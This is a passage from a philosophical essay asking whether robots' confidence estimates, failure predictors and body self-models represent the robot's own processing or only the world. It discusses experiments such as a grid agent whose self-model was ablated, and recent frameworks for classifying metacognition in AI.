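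However, the model's confidence does have some use within the system, because *EmbodiedMonitor* includes it in the log for the next round. A model could therefore give less weight to an earlier report recorded with low confidence. Researchers could test this by changing only the recorded confidence in the log and checking whether the next report changes.

#### A representation judged from outside

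The network that Rabiee and colleagues trained to predict vision errors passes one test for being about the robot, because it predicts whether the robot's distance estimates are wrong. The accuracy of its predictions therefore depends on the content of a perceptual representation. It fails another test because its only input is the camera image. If engineers installed a better vision system without retraining the network, it would go on predicting the old system's errors. A sceptic could also say that the network represents only shiny or featureless surfaces, which happen to be where the old system failed.

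This predictor is closer to what Lau's theory requires than the second-level assessment is, because it concerns perception rather than a forecast. It still lacks most of what the theory requires, including a general system of beliefs that it could influence. None of the estimates in the table is clearly the kind of thought that Rosenthal's theory requires.

### The case that the estimates are about the world

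Anyone with the right information can compute most of these numbers. Israelsen and colleagues allow the evaluator to be a dispatcher, a bakery owner, a city official, a separate monitoring program or the agent itself, and the formula is the same for all of them. If the dispatcher's 80% is about a delivery, the same calculation seems to be about the delivery when the truck's computer runs it too.

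This is a good argument against special access, but a weaker one about what the estimate describes. A doctor and a patient can both judge that the patient's memory is getting worse, and both judgments are about the patient's memory. So an outsider's ability to make an estimate doesn't show that the estimate is about the outside world.

The stronger argument is that a forecast of success is true or false depending on what happens to the truck or the glass. Researchers can measure its calibration without looking inside the robot. In most of these systems, the estimator is also trained only to predict success and failure. Claiming that the number also represents the robot's processing doesn't help explain any of the results.

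### The case that the estimates are about the robot

When a robot gives itself a 30% chance of lifting a glass and hands control to a person, it relies less on its own policy. The delivery robot of Basich and colleagues does the same whenever it asks for approval. If how an estimate is used helps determine what it is about, then an estimate that controls how much a robot relies on its policy is plausibly about that policy.

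Lucky successes support the same conclusion. Suppose a monitor rates the robot's estimate of the glass's position as accurate when it is 3 centimetres off, but the glass slides against a plate and the gripper catches it. The monitor is still wrong about the robot's processing, even though a forecast that the lift would succeed would have been right.

The argument from lucky successes works only for monitors that rate some part of the processing, and most robot estimates don't. The argument from use covers more systems, but Carruthers's account of the monkeys suggests a reply. A robot could hand over control because it forecasts a 30% chance of success if it acts and a 95% chance if the person does. It only has to compare the two forecasts, and neither needs to represent the policy as such.

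The self-directed reading has a clearer advantage when an estimate changes how the robot treats one of its own internal results. A robot might, for example, stop relying on the distances from its cameras, feel for the glass instead, and continue with the task. It couldn't work out which information to ignore from a forecast that the task will fail. Most current systems use their estimates to stop, warn or hand over control, so a world-directed reading is usually enough.

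### Robots that model their own bodies

Roboticists often use the term *self-model* for a robot's model of its own body rather than of its competence. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure by moving, then comparing its sensor readings with those that various possible bodies would have produced. After they removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found another way to walk.

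Later robots have needed less initial information. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a legged robot by Hu and colleagues that learned a model of how its body moves from a single camera mounted on it, without a prior description of its shape. The robot can detect damage by comparing the model's predictions with new images. The survey also describes a humanoid that identified its own body among several by finding the one that moved when it sent a command.

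The robot in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) can identify damage to its legs without a camera. It records its own motion while trying to walk normally, and software simulates how it would move with various parts of its legs missing or broken. The result is a list of ones and zeros that describes the state of each leg.

These models are self-directed, since they represent the robot's own body, but they are first-order because that body is a physical object. A robot represents its left leg as missing in the same way it would represent a table as missing a leg. The model may well improve the robot's forecasts, since a robot that has lost a leg should expect to arrive later, but that forecast is also first-order.

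Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* that blur and image noise made robots' body models worse, along with the planning and damage recovery that relied on them. Cleaning the images and separating the robot from its background restored most of the lost performance. The paper describes robots with such models as "self-aware". A higher-order representation would be a further state, separate from the body model, that marked the model as unreliable because the image was blurred.

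Recovery from damage doesn't prove that a robot has a body model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling, in which a robot builds and maintains a model of its own dynamics, with methods that search directly for a policy that works on the damaged robot. Self-modelling can cope with very large changes, but a robot that recovers might have used either method.

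### Removing an agent's self-model

An agent can also have a model of its own processing. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Yin Jun Phua removed such a model in December 2025 to see whether this would impair the agent's confidence but not its performance.

The agent was a small neural network that moved around a simulated grid. It received a brief, noisy cue of one of two types, then went to one of two places to indicate which type it was. On half the trials, it also had to output a confidence from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the answer was right and lost a point if it was wrong.

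The self-model received 89 numbers from inside the agent and had no direct view of the grid. The numbers described the agent's memory, the contents of a shared workspace, the agent's preferences among seven actions, and its uncertainty, measured in two ways. The agent's confidence came only from the self-model, while the part that chose actions read the workspace directly. Phua removed the self-model by replacing its output with zeros. The table gives averages over 20 separately trained agents.

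| Measure | With self-model | Without self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| AUROC of confidence | 92% | 50% |

Without the self-model, the agents stated a confidence of about 0.54 on every trial. Replacing the self-model's output with random or shuffled values also reduced the AUROC to about 50%, so the confidence depended on what the self-model had learned, not just on having some input.

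Phua compares the result to blindsight. But much of it follows from how the agent was wired, since its confidence came only from the self-model and its actions bypassed the self-model. In a brain, the same pattern would reveal something that researchers hadn't built in.

The experiment also doesn't establish what the self-model represents. During training, the agent received labels for whether its intended answers were correct, so the self-model may have learned to predict correctness without representing the states that produced the answers. The cue's clarity also varied, so confidence that tracked only clarity could have had a high AUROC. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions predicted correctness only about 5 points worse than the self-model. The tasks were very simple, and the agents learned by imitating a program that already had access to the answers. Phua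 says it is not yet known whether agents could learn calibrated confidence from rewards alone.

Researchers could make the test fairer by training a second group of agents whose confidence came directly from the workspace. If they did equally well, a separate self-model would be unnecessary for accurate confidence on this task. Researchers could also give a third group's confidence system only the cue, to measure how much of the 92% came from the difficulty of the trial.

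### Where recent classifications put self-assessment

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, divides metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control. Burnell and colleagues remark that metacognitive knowledge, which includes a system's knowledge of its own limitations, could in some ways count as "a special case of world knowledge".

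This is plausible for lasting facts about a robot. A gripper's two-kilogram lifting limit is an ordinary fact about an object, and a planner can learn it from a text file that any other planner could read. But the brief remark doesn't cover monitoring, which concerns what a system's processes are currently doing.

Burnell and colleagues treat confidence calibration as a form of monitoring and define it as the ability to estimate how likely an action is to succeed or a response is to be correct. This definition puts a forecast about a glass in the same category as an assessment of the system's own answer. That makes sense in a framework that measures what systems can do regardless of how they do it, but a high score wouldn't show that a system represents its own representations.

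Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, separate the body from the processing. They propose five dimensions for comparing awareness in artificial systems, without assuming that any of the systems are conscious. Two of these are relevant here:

- *Self-awareness* is the ability to monitor and respond to one's own physical states, such as the position of a limb or damage to it.
- *Metacognitive awareness* is the ability to monitor, assess and regulate one's own processing, for example by evaluating confidence or deciding when to opt out.

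A robot can know a lot about itself and little about the world, or the reverse, and knowing more about either isn't always useful. Meertens and colleagues describe a study of a robot swarm that moved boxes. The researchers varied how precisely the robots knew where the boxes were, and whether they could only detect faults or also diagnose them. The swarm with the most information of both kinds wasn't the most efficient.

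The distinction separates body models from second-level assessments, but it can't determine what an ordinary forecast of success represents. Meertens and colleagues assess awareness mainly by behaviour, so that they can compare systems with very different designs. Suppose one robot declines to lift a glass because it predicts that the glass will fall, and another declines because it represents its estimate of the glass's position as unreliable. If they declined the same lifts, they would get the same score for metacognitive awareness.
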